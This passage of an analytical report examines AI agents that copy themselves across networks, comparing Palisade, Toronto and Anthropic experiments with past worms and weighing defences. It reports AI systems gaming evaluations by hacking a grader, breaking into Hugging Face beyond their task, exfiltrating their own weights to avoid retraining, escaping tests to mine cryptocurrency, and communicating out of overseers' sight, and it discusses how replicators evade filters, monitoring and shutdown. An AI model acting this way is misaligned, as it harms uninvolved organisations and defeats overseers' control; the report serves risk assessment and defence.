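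### Copies that make more copies

For an outbreak, the copies must also copy themselves. Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that Qwen3.5-122B had already taken over. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets were different, though, so the copies may not have been any weaker. In these runs, the researchers' software started each new attack. When the copies had to start the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in two of 32 runs.

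An outbreak continues only if each copy makes at least one more on average. That would take about 16 attempts at a success rate of 6%, but only three at 33%. The low success rates in these tests would stop an outbreak only if copies had few chances to try. Each attempt in the tests took an hour or less.

In the best-known run, Qwen3.6-27B went from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, each of which had a different flaw to exploit. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers then ended the run while the last copy was still working. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. At a 33% success rate per hop, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about once in 27 tries.

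In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, tested an AI agent on a closed virtual network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers planted common flaws on them. The agent had to find its own way around the network. It ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

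On average, the agent identified 31.3 flaws, gained a high level of control over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The longest line of copies reached seven generations. The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 machines divided by 31.3 flaws.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports success rates of about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying in what appears to be the same study. Multiplied together, they come to 37% for all three stages. If these are rates for single attempts, the agent reached 62% of the network by retrying, and one-attempt tests like Palisade's understate what an agent can do in a week. But the agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, and it failed to reach more than a third of the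 machines even though the researchers had made them vulnerable.

Some of the 20.4 copies were also incomplete, because only machines with a suitable GPU could run the model. The others ran a lightweight program that sent its questions to the model on an infected machine with a GPU. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm therefore has no single point of control. But if only a few infected machines had GPUs, defenders could stop most of the others from making decisions by disconnecting those few.

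The agent also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. A conventional worm can use a new flaw only after somebody adds it to the code. Guan and colleagues suggest that an AI-driven worm could act within days of a warning, sooner than many organisations install patches. The agent did this with only three flaws, in a network where the researchers knew it would meet them, so the test shows that an agent can exploit new flaws from warnings but not how often it would succeed.

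### Did Anthropic's worm spread?

Press accounts of Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026 differ on whether anything spread by itself. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* describes medium-sized models that could do many of the steps, then reports that "the models were able to replicate across a simplified test network". The original post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), attributes these two results to different models. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole simplified test.

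Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes that test, which used eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, each with a way in that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. On each machine it reached, it set up Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, while GLM-5.2 kept running on a separate server because it was too big for the devices. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

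So an agent did spread from machine to machine without a person guiding it, but the model that made the decisions never copied itself. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who led the 2005 study of Blaster, called the self-replicating label "somewhat of a misnomer". He expects a real AI botnet to run a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. The small devices in the Toronto test already worked much like that.

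The household devices were used in separate experiments, in which nothing spread. In one, Qwen3.5-9B got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. Another experiment split one copy of Gemma4-26B, a Google model, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

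Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their historical rate, as measured by a general index of AI capability. The forecast assumes that the trend will continue and that models with the same score will be equally good at replication. Palisade's results give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because skill at replication moved in jumps. GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in 85 runs, and GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36 runs a few months later. Such jumps could bring the date forward as easily as delay it. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027.

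### How fast the copies spread

All of these agents were slow compared with the fastest worms. Even a Code Red copy needed only about 33 minutes to infect its first victim. Each hop in Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes, even though the agent already knew the name of its next target. In the Toronto test, growing from one copy to about 21 in a week would mean doubling roughly every 38 hours at a steady pace, though by the growth equation the doubling would have been faster at first.

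A self-copying AI would spread even more slowly across household devices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimated that setting up a copy on its TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B. Defenders would have days to react, which they did not have against Code Red or Slammer.

Anthropic modelled the possible size of such an outbreak on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. If every 15 devices shared one copy of Gemma4-26B, the network could run about 133,000 copies. Its total computing power would equal about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Palisade needed two H100s to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B, so the network would have enough computing power for only about 20 copies of that model at its normal speed. Even this estimate may be too high, because the test boxes were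 on one local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to exchange data.

Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work, but the copies would work at the same time, so the outbreak could take far less time than that. Going from one machine to two million takes 21 doublings. If every copy made another in 28 hours, that would take less than a month, and at 150 hours it would take a little over four months. Both figures assume that a copy spends no time searching, never fails and never runs out of devices it can break into. Slow spread does not rule out a large outbreak, but it gives people a long time to notice.

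ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report, notes that Zhou and Freeman called their estimate rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet. They expect household devices to become more powerful and capable models to become smaller.

### What the researchers supplied

A real replicator would have to do several things that the researchers did for the agents or made easier.

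| | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic's network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Named in the instruction | Found by the agent, inside a closed network | Eight prepared machines |
| Way in | One simple flaw in each target | Common flaws planted in the network | Left open on purpose |
| What ended up on the target | A complete model | A complete model or a light program | A smaller model than the one in charge |
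| Hardware | One or two data-centre GPUs for each copy | A GPU on some machines | A separate server for the large model |

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. They also acknowledge that the targets made it easier than usual to get from the website to the rest of the machine. Anthropic did not test its agents against real security controls either.

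The need for GPUs may be the biggest obstacle to spreading. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and only a small share of servers on the internet have the hardware to run it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable servers that have both GPUs and a flaw the agent can use. In the terms used for earlier worms, the vulnerable population is small, but they expect it to grow as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

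These results don't settle how easily defenders would notice a replicator. Sending a model to a new machine means moving many gigabytes, which Tom's Hardware thinks would make an outbreak on household devices very easy to spot. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic sees a trade-off between speed and stealth that favours defenders. Air and colleagues are less confident, because companies that work with AI routinely move files this large. They cite an estimate that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder, and a chain with hour-long hops could reach many machines in that time. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so it may have been easier to detect than one a criminal would release.

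Some choices in these tests make the agents look weaker than they could be. Air and colleagues ran their models with general-purpose software and did no extra training for the task. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models, which can reason well enough but lack detailed knowledge that other software can supply.

### Ability and inclination

In all three studies the researchers wanted the agents to spread, so the results show what agents can do when directed to, but not whether they would try it unasked. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as success on the tasks rose to 60%. Other researchers have seen attempts in situations designed to provoke them. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a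 cluster of machines.

AI agents have carried out at least one real break-in without being told to. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. AFP's account does not mention them copying themselves to other machines.

An agent's own inclination to copy itself matters less if a person is willing to tell it to. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their hacking. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made much the same point about Palisade's work. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI, a British research group, notes that states have carried out the recent major worm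 attacks because better security has made them so difficult. It expects many others to follow if AI makes worms easier to build.

### Outside opinion

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's study came from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and he detected "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has interests at stake, since it sells AI models, it filed to list its shares soon after publishing the study, and critics accuse it of encouraging regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies were worried about each other's recklessness.

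Martin's criticism fits the TV-box experiment better than the network test, and it does not apply to the Palisade and Toronto studies, whose agents did set up working copies of the models that directed them. But all of this evidence is recent. Chandrasekaran said that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's results, and according to Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, the Toronto study had not been peer reviewed. Palisade's results are the easiest for other researchers to check, because it has published its test software and records of its runs. The Toronto group plans to release its test network but give the worm only to researchers it has vetted.

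Other specialists were more worried. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not involved in the worm study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, took a middle position in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). She thought it reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but said nobody yet knew how likely that was.

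Bailey accepts that self-replicating models are coming but doubts that they will do anything new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each one. Bailey expects AI to take over that work and so change the costs of attack and defence, but he does not think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. The Toronto study is better evidence, since its agent worked out attacks on Linux, Windows and small devices without a person adapting it to each.

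## Which limits a capable AI replicator would remove

The agents in these tests adapted their attacks to each machine, which no earlier worm could do. That ability would remove some of the limits on worm damage and hardly affect others. Two properties of an AI system matter here. Capability is how well it can find flaws, write working code and set up copies. Goal-directedness is how persistently it pursues an aim, for instance by retrying after a failure or getting round an attempt to stop it. A worm had only the capability its author wrote into it. After its release, only the author could still pursue an aim, and most authors soon stopped.

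| Limit on past worms | What would remove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Modest or narrow goals | Goal-directedness, if the aim calls for harm or for other people's machines | Weak: agents have broken into real systems, but there is no known case of one spreading between them on its own |
| Errors in the code | Both | Fair: agents in tests recover from some mistakes and still make many |
| Chance | Neither, though a persistent agent could recover from some bad luck | Mostly calculation |
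| Patching | Capability, in part | Fair: tests with planted flaws, and human teams that use AI |
| Filtering | Capability, for filters that look for known code; neither, for firewalls that are already on | Fair |
| Coordinated response | Both, in part | Weak: no defender has yet faced a replicator |
| Small number of targets | Capability, but AI models need hardware that few machines have | Fair |

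### Three kinds of goal

Worms did limited harm to each machine in large part because their writers had modest aims. Capability does not give an AI an aim, so whether this limit remains depends on what the AI is trying to do, meaning only what its behaviour keeps working towards.

An AI that aims to cause harm would resemble Witty or NotPetya. It would have no reason to spare a machine it no longer needs, and little reason to hide once it has done the damage. Such an aim would most likely come from a person's instructions. The only deliberate limit on the harm would then be a narrow choice of target, as with Witty and NotPetya.

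An AI trying to persist has a reason to stay quiet, because it needs machines that keep working and owners who don't look closely. Conficker's operators needed the same. The harm per machine per day would be low, but it could continue for a very long time. The AI would also use up its hosts' computing power and keep access that it could later use for something worse.

Air and colleagues describe an argument for expecting AI agents to develop a motive to replicate. Companies train agents for longer and longer tasks, and an agent with a long task does better if it survives, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. The evidence so far comes from cases where researchers provoked the behavior. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied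 out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% of trials without that training. Air and colleagues think current systems may not yet have a lasting motive to replicate.

An AI with some other task has no interest in causing harm or, at first, in persisting. It breaks into a machine to get something useful, and any damage is a by-product. This can become hard to distinguish from wanting to persist, because more computing power helps with almost any task. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by researchers linked with Alibaba in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

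### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of incidental harm is from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. For the test, OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous activity (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

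The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. AFP reported, in a story carried by ETV Bharat, that they were apparently looking for the test's answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that they had tried to hack into the "grader" that judged their performance. He added that they had attacked targets unrelated to the task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Tom's Guide quotes the essay at length in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

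Amodei also wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The agents' aim probably explains this, since wiping Hugging Face's systems would not have raised their score. But that aim did not keep them away from a company that had no part in the test. The harm from such an agent depends on whose systems it goes through to reach its goal, and the same behaviour at a hospital could have done much more harm.

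OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents could communicate with one another. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that this came to light only after the break-in.

Anthropic then checked its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems. This time the cause was a misunderstanding with a partner, which had left the test environments connected to the internet even though Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise.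 An agent that would avoid real targets can still harm them, because it may not know which targets are real.

These incidents were break-ins rather than outbreaks, so they provide little evidence of how far an agent would spread. They do show that a non-malicious goal doesn't reliably limit whom an agent attacks.

### Errors and luck

A capable AI would make fewer coding errors, and its persistence would let it correct some of those that remained. GovAI lists error reduction as one way AI could make worms more harmful.

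There is already some evidence that AI shortens the time people need to write a worm. In September 2026 the security company Calif announced WeWorm, a demonstration worm that spread through calls on the messaging app WeChat. Calif says its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week (quoted in Willison, 2026). It says this used to take a larger team months. Calif's staff still chose the target and worked out how to test the worm safely, and the estimate of the time saved is the company's own.

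An agent that runs the attack itself also makes mistakes, but they affect an outbreak differently. Code Red's fixed seed slowed every copy in the same way until somebody corrected it. In Palisade's tests, the failures varied from run to run, and many were ordinary faults, such as file transfers that took too long. Such mistakes lower the average success rate without stopping every copy, and no single correction removes them.

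Copies of the same model share some weaknesses because they have the same weights. Michael Bailey, a worm researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour as thoroughly as some existing worms can. Anthropic did not attempt this, but it found that copies could leave notes for their successors, which then got better at setting up a model. So an outbreak could correct some of its errors over generations without human help.

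Luck mostly does not depend on either property. An outbreak that starts from one slow copy can simply die out. Suppose that each copy makes four attempts to spread and that one attempt in three succeeds, so that it leaves 1.33 new copies on average. Let q be the chance that everything descended from one copy eventually dies out. This happens only if each of the four attempts either fails, with probability 2/3, or produces a copy whose own line dies out, with probability q/3. So

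q = (2/3 + q/3)⁴

and the solution below 1 is about 0.43. Even though the average copy more than replaces itself, the outbreak fails 43% of the time. With six attempts each, q falls to 0.13. Slammer was never at this kind of risk, because each early copy found about seven victims a minute.

Chance therefore matters more for a slow AI replicator than it did for the fast worms, but only at the beginning. Once there are ten copies, the replicator dies out only if all ten lines fail. If each line has a 43% chance of failing, the probability of that is about one in 4,500.

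A lucky discovery such as WannaCry's kill switch would probably protect people for less time against a capable AI. That switch kept working partly because the people behind WannaCry gave up. An AI that noticed its copies were failing could look for the reason, though it might not find it.

### Does patching one flaw still stop a worm?

Guan and colleagues argue that patching worked against earlier worms because each one carried a fixed set of attacks, so closing the few flaws those attacks used was enough to stop it. An agent that works out a new attack for each machine has no fixed set, so closing one flaw removes only one of its routes.

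An agent that can use several flaws could reach more machines than a worm that uses one. About two thirds of Windows machines had the patch for Conficker's flaw after two to three months, which left a third open to it. Suppose an agent can use any of five flaws and owners have patched each one on two thirds of machines. If the patches are independent, only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the machines have all five, so 87% are open. In practice, an owner who installs one patch usually installs the others, so the true share would be between 33% and 87%.

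However, some flaws are far more useful to an attacker than others. GovAI's analysis focuses on "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by a user and give the attacker extensive control. The experts and forecasters it surveyed broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work on a destructive worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. The Toronto agent relied on common flaws in poorly maintained machines. There are many such machines, but a company that keeps its systems up to date and separates its networks would be largely out of the agent's reach.

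A flaw that nobody has patched yet would expose the well-maintained machines too. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers, but GovAI cites an estimate that about 400 million ran versions of Windows it could have infected if there had been no patch. Models have since become much better at writing attacks, and GovAI says they improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. However, when GovAI was writing, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards.

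A capable AI would therefore partly remove the limit that patching sets. Patching still permanently removes machines from the vulnerable population, but each patch removes fewer of them than it used to.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but GovAI's comparison of the two sides is mixed. GovAI thinks AI that writes attacks favours attackers, AI that writes patches favours defenders, and AI that finds flaws could favour either. Much depends on whether both sides' models find the same flaws, because then each repair removes a flaw that attackers could have used. But the overlap has to be very high to stop worms, because a worm may need only one flaw. If attackers find 20 flaws and software makers have already fixed 90% of them, two remain.

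GovAI expects installing patches to remain the main delay, since AI helps less with that than with writing them, and it thinks this favours attackers for roughly the first three months. Defenders gain more in the longer run because they can test a program before its release. Major operating systems get a new release about once a year, so GovAI suggests that this benefit would begin to appear six to twelve months after the AI tools do.

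GovAI asked its respondents about a policy of giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before its weights become public. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. GovAI's own timetable gives the doubts about length some support, because four months is enough time to write many patches but not to replace most old software with the better-tested versions.

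Nicolas Papernot, one of the leaders of the Toronto study, regards its result as a present danger but opposes restricting open-weight models. He accepts that malicious people could build self-copying agents around them. He wants researchers to have wider access to advanced AI because they need it to develop defences. His group proposes turning its worm into a tool that finds and repairs flaws.

Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that almost any published method for removing safeguards from open models works, which is a reason to think such safeguards would not achieve much. This supports Papernot's view of models that are already public, but counts against it for models that are not yet public, because nobody can add dependable safeguards after release.

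AI can do little to protect devices that never get updates. The Irish Times notes that many household gadgets come from makers that have gone out of business, or that sold cheap hardware with poor security from the start. The measures that help with these devices are old ones. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, and Bailey recommends patching, isolation and good passwords, saying that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-secured devices. Engadget's reporter says such measures are notoriously hard to put into practice, and the slow clean-up of Conficker supports this.

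### Filters and control points

Filters that recognise a worm by its content would work less well against a capable AI. One captured sample of Slammer was enough to identify every copy, but an agent that writes its attacks as it goes leaves no common sample. Air and colleagues found the same variety after the break-in, when their agents moved the model and set it up differently from run to run. The weights stay the same, but companies that work with AI copy the same public files for legitimate reasons, so a filter that blocked the weights would block those companies too.

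Other filters can block an attack without recognising it. A home router drops an unrequested message even if a clever AI sent it. The agent could look for another way in, as criminals did after 2004 by turning to web pages and email. A firewall that is already on therefore slows an agent down and limits its options, but it isn't a complete defence.

GovAI adds that many companies now use systems that watch for unusual behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting a large part of the network. It thinks these systems may limit future worms, even ones that exploit unknown flaws. It also thinks a worm would have to be more complex than WannaCry or NotPetya to get past them, so an AI would have to supply more skill. How well these systems would work against an AI replicator is uncertain, and GovAI says that judging this properly would require classified knowledge.

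Coordinated responses have mostly relied on finding something the worm depends on, such as one web address for WannaCry and the npm registry for Shai-Hulud. An agent that runs its own model has no controller to cut off. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's warning that a replicator would be challenging to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off". Defenders would have to find and disable every copy, as they did with Conficker.

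A goal-directed AI would be harder to contain. By the time Conficker's operators lost control of most of their network and abandoned it, the volunteers blocking them were close to exhaustion. An AI with the goal of persisting might not give up. This is an inference from the assumption that the AI is goal-directed, as nobody has observed an agent keep up such a contest for months.

Internet providers would still have some power to contain infections. Anthropic suggests that they notify customers whose devices are infected and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem. According to Engadget, this approach worked very well against Mirai. That seems to conflict with what Asghari and colleagues found, which is that national clean-up programmes had no visible effect on Conficker. The results may differ because customers can ignore a letter but have to act when they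 lose access to most of the internet.

TechRadar describes another type of replicator that Anthropic considered, which would use stolen accounts on commercial AI services instead of running its own model. This would remove the need for hardware but restore a central point of control, because the provider could detect the activity and close the accounts.

### More targets, less suitable hardware

Several worm outbreaks stayed small because each worm was written for one product or a few kinds of computer. The variety of the Toronto agent's victims suggests that a capable AI would remove much of this limit.

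Guan and colleagues also make an economic argument. Skilled human attackers can tailor an attack to a particular victim, but their time is expensive, so they choose valuable targets. Worms are cheap to spread but can attack only what they were built for. An agent could tailor its attacks and still spread cheaply, they say, because it runs on stolen computers and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Anthropic similarly expects agents to be more willing than people to make the effort to take over household devices. If that is right, some machines that are safe today because nobody finds them worth attacking would no longer be safe.

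An AI replicator, however, needs machines that can run its model. Other machines can only extend the replicator's reach, as the small devices did in the Toronto test. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2, the model that directed Anthropic's network test, takes up more than a terabyte.

Such large files also take time to copy. Qwen3.5-122B is 119 gigabytes, or 952 gigabits. A server sending one gigabit a second needs about 16 minutes to pass it on. A home connection sending 20 megabits a second needs more than 13 hours, during which an owner or provider who is watching could notice the unusual traffic.

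A frontier model acting on its own would also have to steal its weights, which are secret, or build a similar model before it could run anywhere else. Air and colleagues consider these barriers real but not fixed, because smaller open-weight models keep improving.

### Seconds, hours and days

How long a copy takes to make most directly affects what people can do about an outbreak. The table compares the fastest worm with WannaCry and with the two main sets of AI results. GovAI gives WannaCry a doubling time of about 1.2 hours. Ten doublings turn one copy into about 1,000.

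| | Time to double | From one copy to about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Under a minute and a half |
| WannaCry | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| AI agent on Palisade's servers, if every attempt succeeds | 30 to 60 minutes | 5 to 10 hours |
| The same, if attempts take an hour and one in three succeeds | 2.4 hours | About a day |
| AI agent on Anthropic's TV boxes, if every attempt succeeds | 28 to 150 hours | 12 days to two months |

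The AI rows assume that copies never have to search for targets, so the real times would be longer. Even so, an agent on suitable servers could grow about as fast as WannaCry. Slammer spread too fast for anyone to respond in time, but Marcus Hutchins responded to WannaCry on its first afternoon.

Air and colleagues argue that copies made every 30 to 60 minutes would appear faster than people could find and remove them by hand. The median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder. At a doubling time of 2.4 hours, that is enough for 100 doublings, so the agent would run out of machines long before anyone noticed. On the TV boxes, the same delay allows for 1.6 to 8.6 doublings, which would turn one copy into 3 to 380. Defenders could still deal with that many if they knew where to look.

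As in the filtering simulations, an outbreak shrinks if defenders cut off the average copy before it has made one successor. They had 20 minutes to do this against the simulated Code Red worm. They would have three hours against an agent that succeeds in one out of three hour-long attempts, and one to six days against an agent on the TV boxes. People can respond in that time if something alerts them quickly. An automatic system might do so in a company, but the owner of a TV box will probably never check it, so the warning would have to come from the internet provider.

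Slow copying also makes a persistent replicator harder to detect, because it produces fewer new infections a day. Anthropic describes a trade-off between speed and stealth, so an AI trying to cause harm would have reason to spread quickly, while one trying to persist would have reason to stay hidden.

### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents, with the same disregard for their instructions as those in the Hugging Face incident, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months (between March and September 2027) such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

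In the essay, Amodei also proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that American companies coordinate on safety standards, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian rivals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

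Several security specialists told Sabin that the prediction went too far. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel found the idea far-fetched. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that ordinary botnets cost almost nothing to run, while agents need a model and computing power. A company that supplies the model can monitor its use and cut off access, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing. Lee called this dependence a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet.

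The Hugging Face case supports Lee's first point. The agents were running on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could contain them once it knew what they were doing. The Toronto study counts against his second point, because its worm ran for free on the machines it had taken over. But that only works where enough machines have the right hardware, and Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked devices would supply about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips.

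Others thought Amodei's worry reasonable. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to affect the whole world. NotPetya, which started from one Ukrainian accounting program, is a precedent. This supports the claim that swarms could do great damage, but not that they could take control of the internet.

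GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost about $100 billion in 2017, and it uses a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a destructive worm today. It rejects the totals in the trillions that come from multiplying the cost per machine by hundreds of millions of machines. Growth slows as a worm runs out of targets, and defenders respond. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Security has also improved since 2017, and Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had infected.

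Hundreds of billions would therefore be above GovAI's range, but not implausibly far above it, given how uncertain the range is. The claim about the entire internet has much less support. The largest test of a self-copying agent covered 33 machines, and it failed to copy itself to more than a third of them. A persistent botnet on part of the internet is much more plausible, since Conficker kept millions of machines infected for years without any AI.

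### People as the nearer danger

Many specialists expect trouble to come first from people who use AI, and the evidence so far supports them. Varun Chandrasekaran, the Illinois computer engineer, told AFP that "we are seeing this happen at scale". Sabin reports that Google and Anthropic have both described hackers who used groups of agents to automate attacks. In several cases, Anthropic saw malicious users turn to open models after its safeguards had stopped them.

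A person who releases an agent on purpose also faces lower barriers. They can use a model with public weights instead of stealing weights, and they can rent the first machine, which costs $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller models Palisade tested.

GovAI notes that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security left the major attacks to states. If AI makes worms easier to build again, more people will be able to release them, and most people's modest aims will offer less protection. Suppose, hypothetically, that one capable person in a thousand would want to destroy as much as possible. The chance that at least one such person exists is about 10% among 100 capable people and 63% among 1,000.

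From July 2025 to January 2026, GovAI ran a pilot survey of experts and practised forecasters. It asked them to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, with models available to everyone and without safeguards. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

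Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and GovAI treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. GovAI now thinks both dates look too late, since respondents answered before Claude Mythos existed.

The danger from people and the danger from an AI's own behaviour overlap. Robert Morris could not call his worm back, and a person who releases a self-copying agent might not be able to either. After the release, the course of the outbreak would depend more on how the agent responded to attempts to stop it than on what the person intended. Nobody has yet tested that response outside a closed network.
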